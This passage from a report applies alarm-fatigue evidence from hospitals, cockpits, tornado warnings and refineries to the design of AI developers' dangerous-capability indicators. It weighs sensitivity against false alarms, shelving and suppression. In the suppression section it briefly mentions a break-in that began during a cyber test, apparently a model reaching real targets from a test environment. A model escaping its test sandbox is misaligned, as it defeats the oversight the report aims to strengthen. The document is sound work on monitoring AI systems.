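| Bonferroni | 5% | 61% | 75% | 12 |
| Bonferroni with longer tests | 5% | 90% | 82% | 21.5 |
| Two stages of equal quality | 3% | 81% | 87% | 12.8 |
| Looser screen, then a test of double length | 3% | 95% | 89% | 17.2 |
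| Two of three, third test only if needed | 8% | 97% | 73% | 25.2 |

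## How people respond when many alarms are empty

All these figures are for the case where someone acts on every alarm. A developer stops a dangerous model only if the indicator fires and people then do what the framework requires. The chance of stopping a dangerous model is therefore the indicator's sensitivity multiplied by the chance that people act on its alarms. If they act on half the alarms from an indicator with 90 percent sensitivity, that chance is 45 percent.

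Laboratory experiments and hospital studies suggest that people respond more slowly or less often when many alarms require no action. Studies of public warnings are less consistent. None of this evidence comes from AI developers, so they have to judge which of these settings is most like their own.

### Matching the response to the odds

When someone announces a threat and then cancels it, people tend to take the next announcement less seriously. Researchers now call this the cry-wolf effect, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz studied in *Cry Wolf* (1984).

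Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, tested how 138 students responded to aircraft cockpit alarms while working on a task that demanded thought and hand control. Depending on the condition, 25, 50 or 75 percent of the alarms were true. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, which is called probability matching. The other 10 percent responded to all of the alarms or to none.

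Matching is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true, a person who responds to a random quarter makes the right decision 62.5 percent of the time (0.25² + 0.75²), while a person who ignores every alarm is right 75 percent of the time. Matching also misses three-quarters of the real problems, whereas responding to every alarm would catch them all.

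The next table shows what would happen in the running example if responders at an AI developer behaved like most of these students. It multiplies each method's sensitivity by its predictive value, because a matcher acts on a share of alarms equal to the predictive value.

| Method | Sensitivity | Predictive value | Protection if responders match |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 90% | 27% | 24% |
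| Bonferroni | 61% | 75% | 46% |
| Two stages of equal quality | 81% | 87% | 70% |
| Two of three | 97% | 73% | 71% |
| Looser screen, then a test of double length | 95% | 89% | 85% |

The Bonferroni correction detects far fewer dangerous models than uncorrected indicators do, but here it gives nearly twice the protection.

The figures for the two-stage methods assume that staff always run the second test. With the looser screen, only about 9 percent of first alarms are true. If testers also matched their follow-up rate to the share of alarms that are true, they would follow up fewer than one first alarm in ten, and protection would fall from 85 percent to about 8 percent. A developer that uses a loose screen should therefore have the second test start automatically.

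### When people can check the alarm

Responders who can examine the evidence behind an alarm should do better than the table suggests, because they can act on the true alarms and dismiss the false ones. But checking takes time and can distract them from other work.

In *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler distinguish two responses to a warning system. Compliance is the tendency to act when an alarm sounds, and reliance is the tendency not to act while it is silent. In principle, missed detections should weaken only reliance, and false alarms should weaken only compliance, since false alarms give no reason to doubt the system when it is silent.

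Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this on 32 students who did two tasks at once. The students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place. They also watched a deliberately hard-to-read gauge and pressed a key if its value left a safe range, which happened in 40 of 80 trials. Three of the four groups had an automated aid that announced when the value left the range.

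| Aid | True alarms | False alarms | Missed failures | Average response time to a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 seconds |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 seconds |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 seconds |

The aid prone to false alarms flagged every failure, but its users took more than twice as long to respond as students with no aid. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings. They agreed with 93 percent of the true alarms and 35 percent of the false ones, which suggests that they usually looked at the gauge before deciding and sometimes misread it.

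False alarms also made users less willing to rely on the aid when it was silent. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so its users could safely have ignored the gauge until an alarm sounded. But even before any alarm in a trial, their joystick errors were around twice as large as those of students with a perfect aid or no aid, apparently because they were watching the gauge anyway. Misses did not have a similar effect on how users responded to alarms. When the miss-prone aid sounded, its users responded as fast as those with the perfect aid.

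One explanation Dixon and colleagues offer is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses. A user who checks the gauge discovers a false alarm at once, but may not learn of a miss until later, if at all. After enough visible errors, the user may stop distinguishing between the two kinds of error and distrust the whole system. Staff at an AI developer would be in a similar position, because they learn within weeks that an alarm was false but may not learn of a missed capability until long after release.

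The experiment had only about eight students in each group, and they knew in advance which kind of error to expect. Failures occurred in half of all trials. Dangerous capabilities are probably much rarer, so a developer's staff would see fewer true alarms to offset the false ones. A one-second delay would make no difference to an assessment that takes weeks, but the extra checking might carry over if a team that distrusts its indicators repeats tests whose results it would otherwise have accepted.

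### Monitor alarms in hospitals

Hospital monitors raise an alarm when a patient's heart rate, breathing or another vital sign leaves a set range, or when software detects an abnormal heart rhythm. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every alarm in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. The 461 patients set off 2,558,760 alarms. Most appeared only as text on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, an average of 187 per occupied bed per day.

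Nurse researchers examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of abnormal heart rhythm and judged 88.8 percent of them false. One patient, whose heartbeat gave a weak signal on most of the monitor's leads, accounted for 45 percent of the alarms. But even if every alarm from this patient was false, about 80 percent of the alarms from the other patients were also false.

The average hides large differences between indicators. About 97 percent of alarms for one slow heart rhythm were false, compared with 32 percent of alarms for ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart stops pumping effectively. A nurse who judged all rhythm alarms by the average would expect a fibrillation alarm to be false, when about two out of three were true. If an AI developer's biology indicator is much more reliable than its cyber indicator, telling staff only the overall false alarm rate could likewise lead them to assume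 that a biology alarm is false.

Some true alarms also needed no action. The researchers confirmed 502 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm. One patient had 334 of them, and an implanted device ended every episode. Of the remaining 168 episodes, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 were life-threatening. They came from six patients, five of whom died (three had asked doctors not to resuscitate them). Staff could not safely ignore these alarms, even though the important ones were a tiny fraction of the total.

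Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff responded to them. They do describe a widely reported 2010 death in which a patient's heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, issued an alert about such cases in 2013. It named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related sentinel events (incidents that cause death or serious harm), and then made alarm safety a national goal for 2014. Investigators who know that a patient died may be quick to blame fatigue, and their reports include only cases that ended badly. The reports are good evidence that staff sometimes fail to answer a true alarm, but they can't show how much more often this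 happens when false alarms are common.

Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, examined whether nurses at a children's hospital in Philadelphia responded more slowly after more non-actionable alarms. They filmed 36 nurses for 210 hours and judged whether each alarm was actionable. They then measured how long nurses took to enter the room, or look in through a window or door, after a potentially critical alarm. They included only alarms that went off when no clinician was in the room, and grouped them by how many non-actionable alarms the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

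| Non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours | Intensive care: half answered within | Intensive care: 90% answered within | Ward: half answered within | Ward: 90% answered within |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 1.6 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 9.8 minutes | 25.0 minutes |
| 30–79 | 6.3 minutes | 22.5 minutes | 11.6 minutes | 44.6 minutes |
| 80 or more | 16.0 minutes | 32.0 minutes | 8.3 minutes | 63.8 minutes |

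In intensive care, the median response time was ten times as long in the group with the most alarms as in the group with the fewest. On the ward, the median was shortest in the group with the most alarms, but the slowest responses became much slower. A developer that tracked only its typical time to follow up an alarm could miss this kind of slowdown.

In intensive care, about three-quarters of the alarms correctly reflected the patient's condition, but only 13 percent called for action, so most of the alarms that needed no action were accurate. If nurses respond more slowly after such alarms, specialists may do the same after early warnings like the ones Google believes its cyber indicator gives.

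The study doesn't prove that the alarms caused the delays. It was too small to adjust for workload or for how ill each child was. The delays could also have caused some of the alarms, because a loose sensor may keep setting off alarms until someone fixes it. A nurse who was busy elsewhere would then return to a patient with many recent alarms. Bonafide and colleagues say only that alarm fatigue could explain their findings.

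Later reviews show that the complaint is common. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) found 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Thirty reported negative effects, 14 positive effects and 4 a mixture. In some cases, staff switched alarms off because earlier experience had worn them out. The count includes studies of interruptions and workload as well as missed alarms, so it doesn't measure how much protection hospitals lose.

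### Why people stop responding

People may respond less to alarms for at least three reasons. Desensitisation means an alarm loses its effect through repetition. Overload means people get more alarms than they have the time or attention to check. Reasonable discounting means people have learned how rarely an alarm matters and give it correspondingly little weight.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested the first two explanations with records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York. The clinicians had received about 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and about 330,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies.

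If desensitisation were the main cause, clinicians should have accepted new reminders less often as the months passed. The six newly introduced reminders in the study showed no such pattern. But Ancker and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks. *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* (2025), a small survey of 70 nurses at a German hospital, found no significant difference in reported fatigue between those who worked more than eight days a month and those who worked fewer, which gives no clear support to the idea that exposure steadily adds to fatigue.

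The evidence for overload is stronger. With each additional reminder per visit, clinicians became 30 percent less likely to accept any given reminder. The number of patients they saw in a year made no difference, so the problem seems to come more from alerts arriving together than from a busy schedule. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) describes a British study in which nurses with more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance than those with fewer than 10. That study relied partly on nurses' self-reports at a single point in time.

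Reasonable discounting could explain why clinicians were less likely to accept reminders when more of the reminders were repeats. More than a quarter of reminders repeated one that the same clinician had already received for the same patient that year. Acceptance fell by 10 percent for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of repeats. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a source of overload, because they take effort to dismiss and seldom add information. But a clinician who decided in March that a reminder didn't apply to a patient also has good reason to dismiss it in June. Low acceptance may account for part of the association, since a reminder is more likely to come back if nobody acted on it.

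The clearest sign of discounting comes from a second hospital study, *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and Holmes, 2017). Fewer than 1 percent of the alarms were actionable, and nurses took over ten minutes on average to respond. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Alarm fatigue* (2017), they responded faster to alarms for lethal heart rhythms, and also if they had previously dealt with an alarm that needed intervention. People would behave this way if they were estimating how likely an alarm was to need action and how serious the consequences could be, whereas neither desensitisation nor overload readily explains the pattern. Similarly, *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) found that nurses use clinical details and context to decide how to respond.

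Nurses in the 2017 study also responded faster early in a shift and when they had only one patient, which suggests that tiredness and overload matter too. Nurses with less than a year's experience were among the fastest. That could be because experienced nurses have become desensitised, or because they have had longer to learn that most alarms are empty.

Override rates are not enough to tell these explanations apart. A 2006 review by van der Sijs and others, cited by Ancker and colleagues, found that clinicians overrode between 49 and 96 percent of drug-safety alerts. Rates have remained high since. In *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2023), doctors at one hospital overrode 92 percent of 7,098 alerts. They may have correctly judged that those alerts were irrelevant, or they may have dismissed alerts without reading them and made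 some dangerous mistakes. Someone has to review the individual decisions to find out which.

The 2006 review also found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share that clinicians overrode, which is evidence against the idea that clinicians override alerts simply because they receive too many. Responses can also depend on who receives the alert. In the New York records, nurse practitioners accepted 0.9 percent of drug alerts and physicians accepted 0.2 percent, and the gap remained after adjusting for differences in their patients and alerts.

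Asking people whether they feel fatigued isn't reliable either. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026), some hospital staff said that useless alerts caused them little fatigue because they had stopped relying on them. If a developer's staff felt the same way, a survey would find no problem, even though they might well ignore the next true alarm. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) notes that researchers haven't established how strongly the number of alarms affects fatigue, or agreed on how to measure fatigue.

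The distinction matters because each cause has a different remedy. An overloaded team needs fewer alarms at once or more people, whereas a new alarm sound would help only with desensitisation. If a team discounts alarms because most of them are false, its behaviour should improve once a larger share are true. (Hospitals have tried several ways of cutting alarms, which "Reducing the alarms that reach people" covers.)

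### Tornado warnings

The evidence is less clear for warnings to the public. About 75 percent of American tornado warnings are false alarms, so forecasters have long worried that people will stop taking shelter.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, found little sign that false alarms made residents of the southeastern United States less likely to respond to warnings. Across four surveys with 4,162 participants, neither the actual share of false alarms in a person's county nor the number of warnings predicted whether that person took protective action. Residents thought warnings were more accurate than they were, and their estimates of the false-alarm ratio were unrelated to the true figure. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely to take shelter.

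The economists Simmons and Sutter reached a different conclusion in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009). Using records that began in 1986, they compared tornado casualties in parts of the country with different false-alarm ratios. Simmons explains in The Christian Science Monitor's *Tornado watchers are missing more storms, giving shorter notice* that a tornado is more likely to kill people in areas where false alarms have been more common than average.

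Surveys depend on what people say they do, which may differ from what they do when a siren sounds. Casualty records measure the outcome that matters, but places with many false alarms may also differ in housing, terrain or the time of day when tornadoes strike, and a statistical model may not remove all of these differences. It is also unclear how residents could respond to a false-alarm ratio they don't know. They might respond instead to a few memorable false alarms, or to the reactions of local broadcasters and officials who know the record better.

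### Which setting an AI developer resembles

An AI developer receives alarms about as rarely as the public receives tornado warnings. In the running example, 48 readings a year produce an average of 2.4 false alarms, whereas a nurse in the group with the most alarms had at least 80 from one patient in two hours. Desensitisation is therefore unlikely to be the developer's main problem. However, several alarms would go off together if a strong model approached many thresholds at once, and this could cause overload if the same few specialists had to investigate them all.

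In other ways, the developer's staff are more like nurses. They investigate each alarm themselves, record the conclusion and know how many earlier alarms were false. Reasonable discounting is therefore the most likely of the three, and it takes only a few false alarms. Someone who initially considers every share of true alarms from 0 to 100 percent equally likely would estimate a 50 percent chance that the first alarm is true. After n alarms that all prove false, the standard formula gives a chance of 1/(n + 2) for the next one, so four false alarms reduce the estimate to one in six.

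At least four Gemini models have set off Google's cyber alert, and Google judged each to be below the capability threshold. Applying the formula to that record would give a 17 percent chance that the next alert involves a model at the threshold. But if the next model is more capable, the prior probability behind that estimate is out of date.

Another difference is that an AI developer's staff may be under commercial pressure to release a model, and a record of false alarms gives them a respectable argument for doing so. A nurse has no particular reason to hope that an alarm is false, except to save time. The experiments and hospital studies don't include this commercial incentive, so they could understate how much false alarms would weaken responses at a developer. They could also overstate it, because a framework that requires a written response to every alarm makes it harder to ignore one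 by accident.

### Whether a possible disaster justifies many false alarms

A common defence of sensitive indicators is that missing a disaster is far worse than investigating a false alarm. If missing a dangerous model is 200 times as bad as a false alarm, it is worth responding to any alarm with more than about a 0.5 percent chance of being true. In the running example, 27 percent of alarms are true, which is well above that threshold.

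The same reasoning can justify a lower alarm threshold. The looser screen, for example, raises sensitivity from 90 to 98 percent and adds about 90 false alarms for each additional dangerous model it detects. That trade is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is 200 times as bad as a false alarm.

This calculation assumes that people respond to alarms as reliably after the change as before. Suppose instead that a developer can choose between two indicators. The more sensitive one detects 90 percent of dangerous models, but it gives so many false alarms that people act on only 60 percent of its alarms. The more selective one detects 81 percent, and people act on 90 percent of its alarms. These response rates are illustrative.

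| Indicator | Sensitivity | Chance that people act | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| More sensitive | 90% | 60% | 54% |
| More selective | 81% | 90% | 73% |

The more selective indicator gives better protection even though it misses nearly twice as many dangerous models. A worse potential disaster doesn't change this ranking, because the harm prevented grows in the same proportion for both indicators. If a dangerous release would do 1,000 units of harm, the more sensitive indicator prevents 540 on average and the more selective one 730. With ten times the harm, the figures are 5,400 and 7,300, so the choice matters more. The more sensitive indicator would give better protection only if people acted on more than 81 percent of its alarms.

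Defenders of sensitive indicators can argue that people also take the stakes into account. Nurses respond faster to alarms for lethal rhythms, and the tornado surveys found no link between the actual number of false alarms and people's willingness to take shelter. The students in Bliss's experiment matched their response rate to the odds that an alarm was real, but they had far less at stake than specialists who understand that a miss could be catastrophic. Those specialists might investigate every alarm, even if they expect most to be false. The response rate would then stay high, and the original argument would hold. The dispute is therefore largely about how much response rates fall, and a developer can't settle it by pointing to how bad a miss would be.

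The original argument also works when the required action starts automatically. If an alarm immediately restricts access to a model without anyone's approval, the response rate is 100 percent and the more sensitive indicator gives better protection, 90 percent against 81. This is a reason to automate precautions that are easy to reverse. Few developers would let a single score cancel a release in the same way, so people will still make the most important decisions. (Hospitals have also tested drug alerts that doctors couldn't simply dismiss, a trial that "Deciding whether an alarm may be overridden or its threshold moved" describes.)

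The Christian Science Monitor reports that weather forecasters now require stronger evidence before they issue a tornado warning. As a result, they give fewer false alarms, but they miss more tornadoes and give people less time to take cover. Simmons sees merit in the change because he associates false alarms with casualties. If the surveys are right that false alarms barely affect behaviour, the change has little benefit to offset the missed tornadoes and shorter warnings.

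A late response can also be as bad as none. Suppose the safety buffer gives a developer 12 weeks between an alarm and its models reaching the capability threshold, and the safeguards take eight weeks to prepare. Work on the safeguards must then start within four weeks of the alarm. If staff who expect another false alarm take five weeks to start, the safeguards will be a week late, even though the indicator worked and the staff responded.

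The same trade-off applies when a developer adds an indicator for a new danger. Suppose it has 11 equally sensitive indicators for equally likely and equally serious dangers, and people act on 90 percent of the alarms. A twelfth indicator covers one more danger, but if its false alarms reduce the response rate for the whole set below 82.5 percent (11/12 of 90 percent), the developer is worse protected overall than it was with 11.

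It is uncertain whether false alarms of one kind weaken the response to another. In Dixon's experiment, false alarms about the gauge disrupted a separate joystick task, but the experiment used only one kind of alarm. Ancker and colleagues studied two kinds and unexpectedly found that clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit were more likely to accept reminders about recommended care. Those clinicians may have differed in other ways, so the result doesn't show that additional alerts help. But it does mean a developer should record response rates separately for each domain before assuming that frequent cyber alarms have made its staff less attentive to biology alarms.

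## Reducing the alarms that reach people

Oil refineries and chemical plants had to deal with alarm overload long before AI developers did. A large plant can have thousands of alarms and only a few control-room operators to respond to them. Plant engineers have developed ways to decide which conditions deserve an alarm and to keep the rest from reaching operators. Much of this work also applies to capability indicators, although AI developers have far fewer past alarms to learn from.

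### The Milford Haven explosion

On 24 July 1994, lightning started a fire at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales. Most of the affected units shut down, but staff kept running the catalytic cracker, which turns heavy oil into petrol. *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes a barrage of alarms over the next five hours. In the last 11 minutes the two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons then escaped from a broken pipe and exploded, injuring 26 people.

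A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, so liquid kept flowing into a vessel but could not drain out. The liquid eventually overfilled the flare system, which burns off unwanted gas. No screen gave an overview of the process, so the operators could not easily see that more liquid was entering the vessel than leaving it. The system displayed 87 percent of its 2,040 alarms as high priority, including many that only gave information, so the alarms did little to direct operators to the problem.

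HSE's investigators recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can effectively monitor and making safety-critical ones easy to distinguish. They also wanted displays that compare what enters each unit with what leaves it. They advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm.

Fewer alarms might not have prevented the explosion. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* also blames poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep a unit running when staff should have shut it down. But too many alarms made the operators less effective when they most needed help.

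### Which conditions deserve an alarm

Plants now follow three main documents. EEMUA 191, now in its fourth edition as EEMUA's *Alarm Systems* (2024), is a guide from an association of companies that run industrial plants. ISA-18.2 is an American standard from the International Society of Automation. IEC 62682 is the international standard, now in its second edition as IEC's *Management of alarm systems for the process industries* (2022).

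According to *Alarm Management* (2021), a presentation by the engineering company ABB, IEC 62682 defines an alarm as a signal to the operator of a malfunction, deviation or abnormal condition "requiring a timely response". A pump that stops as planned therefore should not set off an alarm. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate's *Principles for alarm system design* (2001) classifies a change that never needs a response as an event, which belongs in a log. Under its definition, a response may be purely mental, such as revising one's view of what is wrong. That exception is sensible, but people could easily use it to justify keeping a useless alarm.

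Until the 1970s, each alarm took up space on a wall panel, so engineers had to justify adding it, which helped to enforce this rule. On a modern control system they can add an alarm with a mouse click, and ABB reports that people now use alarms for all sorts of notifications. AI developers face a similar temptation once they have built the software to run automated tests, because adding another benchmark takes little effort and most of the work falls on the people who will have to answer its alarms.

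Plants decide which alarms to keep in a review called alarm rationalisation. A team that includes operators asks what could cause each alarm, what would happen if nobody acted, what the operator should do and how much time there is to do it. ISA also has the team set each alarm's level and priority, and IEC 62682 includes a step for removing the alarms the team rejects.

Suppose an operator needs five minutes to diagnose a problem with a tank and open a drain. A high-level alarm is useful if the tank will overflow 20 minutes after the alarm sounds. If the tank would overflow after two minutes, the operator could not act in time, and the plant needs a lower alarm level or an automatic shut-off.

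An alarm's priority depends on how serious the preventable consequences are and how soon the operator must act. The usual target is for about 80 percent of alarms to be low priority, 15 percent medium and 5 percent high. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate does not treat an alarm that triggers an automatic shutdown as high priority, however dangerous the condition, because the operator has no time to prevent anything.

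Reviewing every alarm takes a lot of work. The IChemE Safety Centre's *Lead Process Safety Metrics Alarm Rationalisation* (2021), a guide from a chemical engineers' body, suggests that an existing plant can often begin with its "bad actors", the alarms that repeat frequently and unnecessarily. But if most alarms have the wrong priority, fixing them one at a time can make matters worse, and the plant needs a full review.

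### Measuring the load on operators

The safety centre also lists targets, which it takes from the 2016 edition of ISA-18.2 and the third edition of EEMUA 191.

| Measure | Target | Poor |
|---|---|---|
| Average alarms per operator console in ten minutes, normal running | About 1 | More than 2 |
| Highest number in any ten minutes | 10 or fewer | More than 20 |
| Share of time in an alarm flood | Under 1% | Over 2.5% |
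| Stale alarms, active for a long period such as 24 hours | Under 5 (ISA) or under 10 (EEMUA) | More than 20 |
| Alarms that switch on and off within a short time | None | More than 5 |

The target of one alarm every ten minutes gives an operator time to assess a problem, correct it and see the process recover before the next alarm. An alarm flood begins when more than ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate drops below five in ten minutes. If the two Milford Haven operators had split their alarms evenly, each would have received 125 in ten minutes.

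ABB reports that after it led a review at an Egyptian gas plant, alarms fell from 400 to 8 per ten minutes and shutdowns fell from 25 to 6 a year. ABB sells such reviews. It also gives no figures for a comparable plant that didn't have one, so other changes may explain some of the drop in shutdowns.

A plant could meet every target in the table by disconnecting its sensors, since the targets measure only how many alarms people receive. ABB's list partly guards against this by also setting a target of zero for unauthorised alarm suppressions and changes to alarm settings. An AI developer that wants to reduce alarms needs a similar safeguard, especially if its managers are keen to release a model. It should track sensitivity alongside the number of alarms.

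### Deadbands, delays and suppression

Plants also use several methods to stop a useful alarm from going off when it has nothing new to report.

A deadband is the gap between the level at which an alarm starts and the level at which it clears. For example, a tank alarm might start at 80 percent full and clear at 75. If the level wobbles between 79 and 81, the operator gets one alarm instead of dozens.

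An on-delay holds back the alarm until the reading has stayed past its limit for a set time, so a brief spike doesn't trigger it. An off-delay keeps the alarm active until the reading has been back to normal for a set time, which turns a burst of short alarms into one longer one. An on-delay leaves the operator less time to respond, so it has to be short compared with the time available.

Short delays could also prevent many hospital alarms. Görges, Markewitz and Westenskow (2009), in *Improving Alarm Performance in the Medical Intensive Care Unit Using Delays and Clinical Context*, watched how staff responded to alarms in an intensive care unit. They calculated that a 14-second delay would have removed half of the alarms that staff ignored or that led to no useful action, and that a 19-second delay would have removed two-thirds of them.

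Suppression by plant state hides alarms that the plant's current state is bound to trigger. During an emergency shutdown, for instance, pumps stop and pressures fall as intended, so the operator needs alarms only for exceptions, such as a valve that fails to close. The Norwegian Petroleum Directorate wants suppressed alarms to remain visible on detailed displays, and it forbids suppression based on an untrustworthy signal.

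Shelving lets an operator remove a nuisance alarm from the main list for a limited time. The Directorate calls it a last resort and suggests recording who shelved an alarm, why, and for how long, with an automatic reminder when the time is up. Some systems shelve alarms automatically. The electricity company National Power did so on an alarm's tenth occurrence in five minutes, according to Honeywell's *Synopsis* of an engineering meeting.

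### What happened when hospitals cut their alarms

*Novel Approach to Cardiac Alarm Management on Telemetry Units* (Whalen and colleagues, 2014) describes one of the best-known hospital programmes. Heart monitors at Boston Medical Center sounded warnings and then reset themselves, so nurses could wait for the noise to stop. On a pilot unit, the hospital changed the default heart-rate limits and turned some of these warnings into crisis alarms, which kept sounding until someone checked the patient. It silenced less important warnings. Audible alarms fell by 89 percent, from about 88,000 a week to about 10,000.

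The team found no harm to patients from missed heart problems, and emergency calls for cardiac arrest and similar crises fell by half. This is reassuring, but serious events are too rare on one unit for a short pilot to show that quieter settings are safe. Suppose a unit missed one serious event a year on average and the new settings doubled that rate. A three-month trial would still have a 61 percent chance of recording no missed events.

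*A Team-Based Approach to Reducing Cardiac Monitor Alarms* (Dandoy et al., 2014) describes changes made on a bone marrow transplant unit at a children's hospital in Cincinnati. Staff set alarm limits to suit each child's age, replaced electrodes and reviewed settings every day, and removed monitors from children who no longer needed them. The median number of alarms per patient per day fell from 180 to 40. Because staff made these changes together, the effect of each one is unknown.

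*Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions to Reduce Alarm Frequency* (Paine and colleagues, 2016) found the same problem across the field. Most programmes combined several changes, and many of the studies had a high risk of bias. The review rated wider alarm limits, alarm delays and frequent electrode replacement as promising but unproven.

A later randomised trial, *Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide and colleagues, 2018), had a less impressive result. Staff on some units of a children's hospital used their daily safety meetings to discuss patients who had many alarms. Alarms fell for these children, but the rate for whole units did not change, because staff discussed too few patients. A developer that reviews only one or two of its indicators could see a similar result unless it picks the ones that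 cause most of the alarms.

These programmes show that hospitals can remove a large share of their alarms, sometimes without new equipment. They are much weaker evidence that this makes patients safer, which would require staff to respond better to the remaining alarms.

### Carrying the methods over to capability indicators

The rule that every alarm must require a response applies to AI developers with little change. The inventory has to list a specific action for each indicator's owner, such as "start the second-stage test within two working days". "Consider the implications" is too vague, because nobody could tell whether the owner had done it. If the team can't agree on any action, the result should become a notice, which goes into a regular report without interrupting anyone.

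A developer should also look for stale alarms, such as Google's cyber alert, which one Gemini model after another has set off. A plant engineer would ask whether such an alarm was set at the wrong level or the plant was operating outside its safe limits. AI developers must ask the same question because an indicator that fires on every new model may be too easy to set off, or every new model may be dangerous.

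Google DeepMind has retired older cyber tests that no longer added information. Retiring a test is reasonable if a harder one for the same capability has already replaced it. Otherwise, the developer would remove an alarm just as its models became good enough to set it off. The order matters because deleting an easy test is quicker than building a realistic replacement.

One investigation can often cover several alarms that have the same cause. If five indicators fire on a strong new model, a single team can first check whether leaked test answers or a fault in the shared testing software explains all five. If neither does, each domain's owner still has to take the required action, because one general improvement can bring five separate dangers. The developer would also benefit from an overview of the kind the operators at Milford Haven lacked, such as one page showing how far the model is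 from the threshold in each domain and how that distance has changed since the last model.

Deadbands are useful when a developer tests successive checkpoints. Suppose an indicator fires when a model solves at least 12 of 20 challenges, and five checkpoints score 12, 11, 12, 11 and 13. Without a deadband, the owner gets three alarms. If the alarm clears only at 9 or below, the owner gets one alarm, which stays open throughout. A deadband removes only repeat alarms, so it doesn't change the chance of getting at least one false alarm.

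A developer could apply the same idea as an on-delay by waiting for two crossings in a row before raising the alarm. On the earlier 20-task test that fires at 10 passes, a harmless model with a true pass rate of 35 percent would then set off the alarm about 1.5 percent of the time instead of 12 percent, provided each run used fresh tasks. But a plant's delay lasts seconds, while the next checkpoint may be weeks away, and after the last checkpoint before a release there is no next one to wait for. The developer should therefore repeat the test immediately on the same checkpoint, which is a short form of the confirmation described earlier.

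Suppression by state is riskier. Suppressing cyber alarms while a model is in a sealed test environment, for instance, relies on the assumption that the model can't reach real targets. The Hugging Face break-in began during a cyber test, so this assumption is the kind of untrustworthy signal that the Norwegian guideline says suppression must not depend on. It is safer to suppress only alarms whose required action is already in place. If a model already has the full cyber safeguards, for example, another alarm that calls for them can become a notice.

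Shelving suits an indicator with a known fault, such as a test whose answers have leaked. The owner records the reason, an end date and what will replace the test in the meantime. While the indicator is shelved, the developer has no measurement for that capability and can't count the absence of an alarm as evidence of safety. Under a rule-out test, the developer still presumes that the capability is present. Shelving a working indicator because its alarm is inconvenient is an override, which needs separate authority.

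### Why plant targets don't transfer

The IChemE Safety Centre warns that industries with different systems have to recalibrate its figures. Some of the measures are meaningless for an AI developer. For example, one target for plants is that the ten most frequent alarms make up no more than 5 percent of the total. With 12 indicators, the ten most frequent always make up at least 83 percent.

The priority split doesn't fit either. The running example produces about three alarms a year, true and false combined. If only 5 percent were high priority, the developer would have one such alarm every six or seven years. Most of its indicators also concern severe harm, so sorting by consequence alone would make nearly all of its alarms high priority, as at Milford Haven. Sorting by the time available to respond works better. An alarm that leaves one week should come before one that leaves six months,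 even if both concern catastrophes.

The reasoning behind the target of one alarm in ten minutes does carry over. If a team needs three weeks to investigate an alarm, the running example's average of 2.4 false alarms a year takes about seven weeks, which is manageable. But if five alarms arrive together and the team investigates them one at a time, it will finish the last in week 15. The earlier safety-buffer example left only four weeks before work on safeguards had to start. The developer needs enough trained people to handle its worst round, and may have to borrow them from other teams for a few weeks.

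Plant engineers know what normal operation looks like because they have months of readings from the same equipment. A new model has no such history, and its normal scores may be well above its predecessor's, so an alarm limit based on old models can be wrong from the first day. If the developer keeps adjusting the limit to suit each new model, the indicator will never warn of steady progress towards danger.

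The other difficulty is that true alarms are rare. A plant can replay last month's alarms to see how a proposed change would have worked, as the safety centre recommends. A developer can replay old test results to learn which indicators cause unnecessary work. But in the running example, each indicator gives a true alarm only about once in 14 years if the rounds are independent, so the developer can hardly ever learn from past results whether a quieter setting would miss a real danger. To estimate that, it has to rely on planted cases, such as models trained to have a milder version of the capability.

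### Reviewing three indicators

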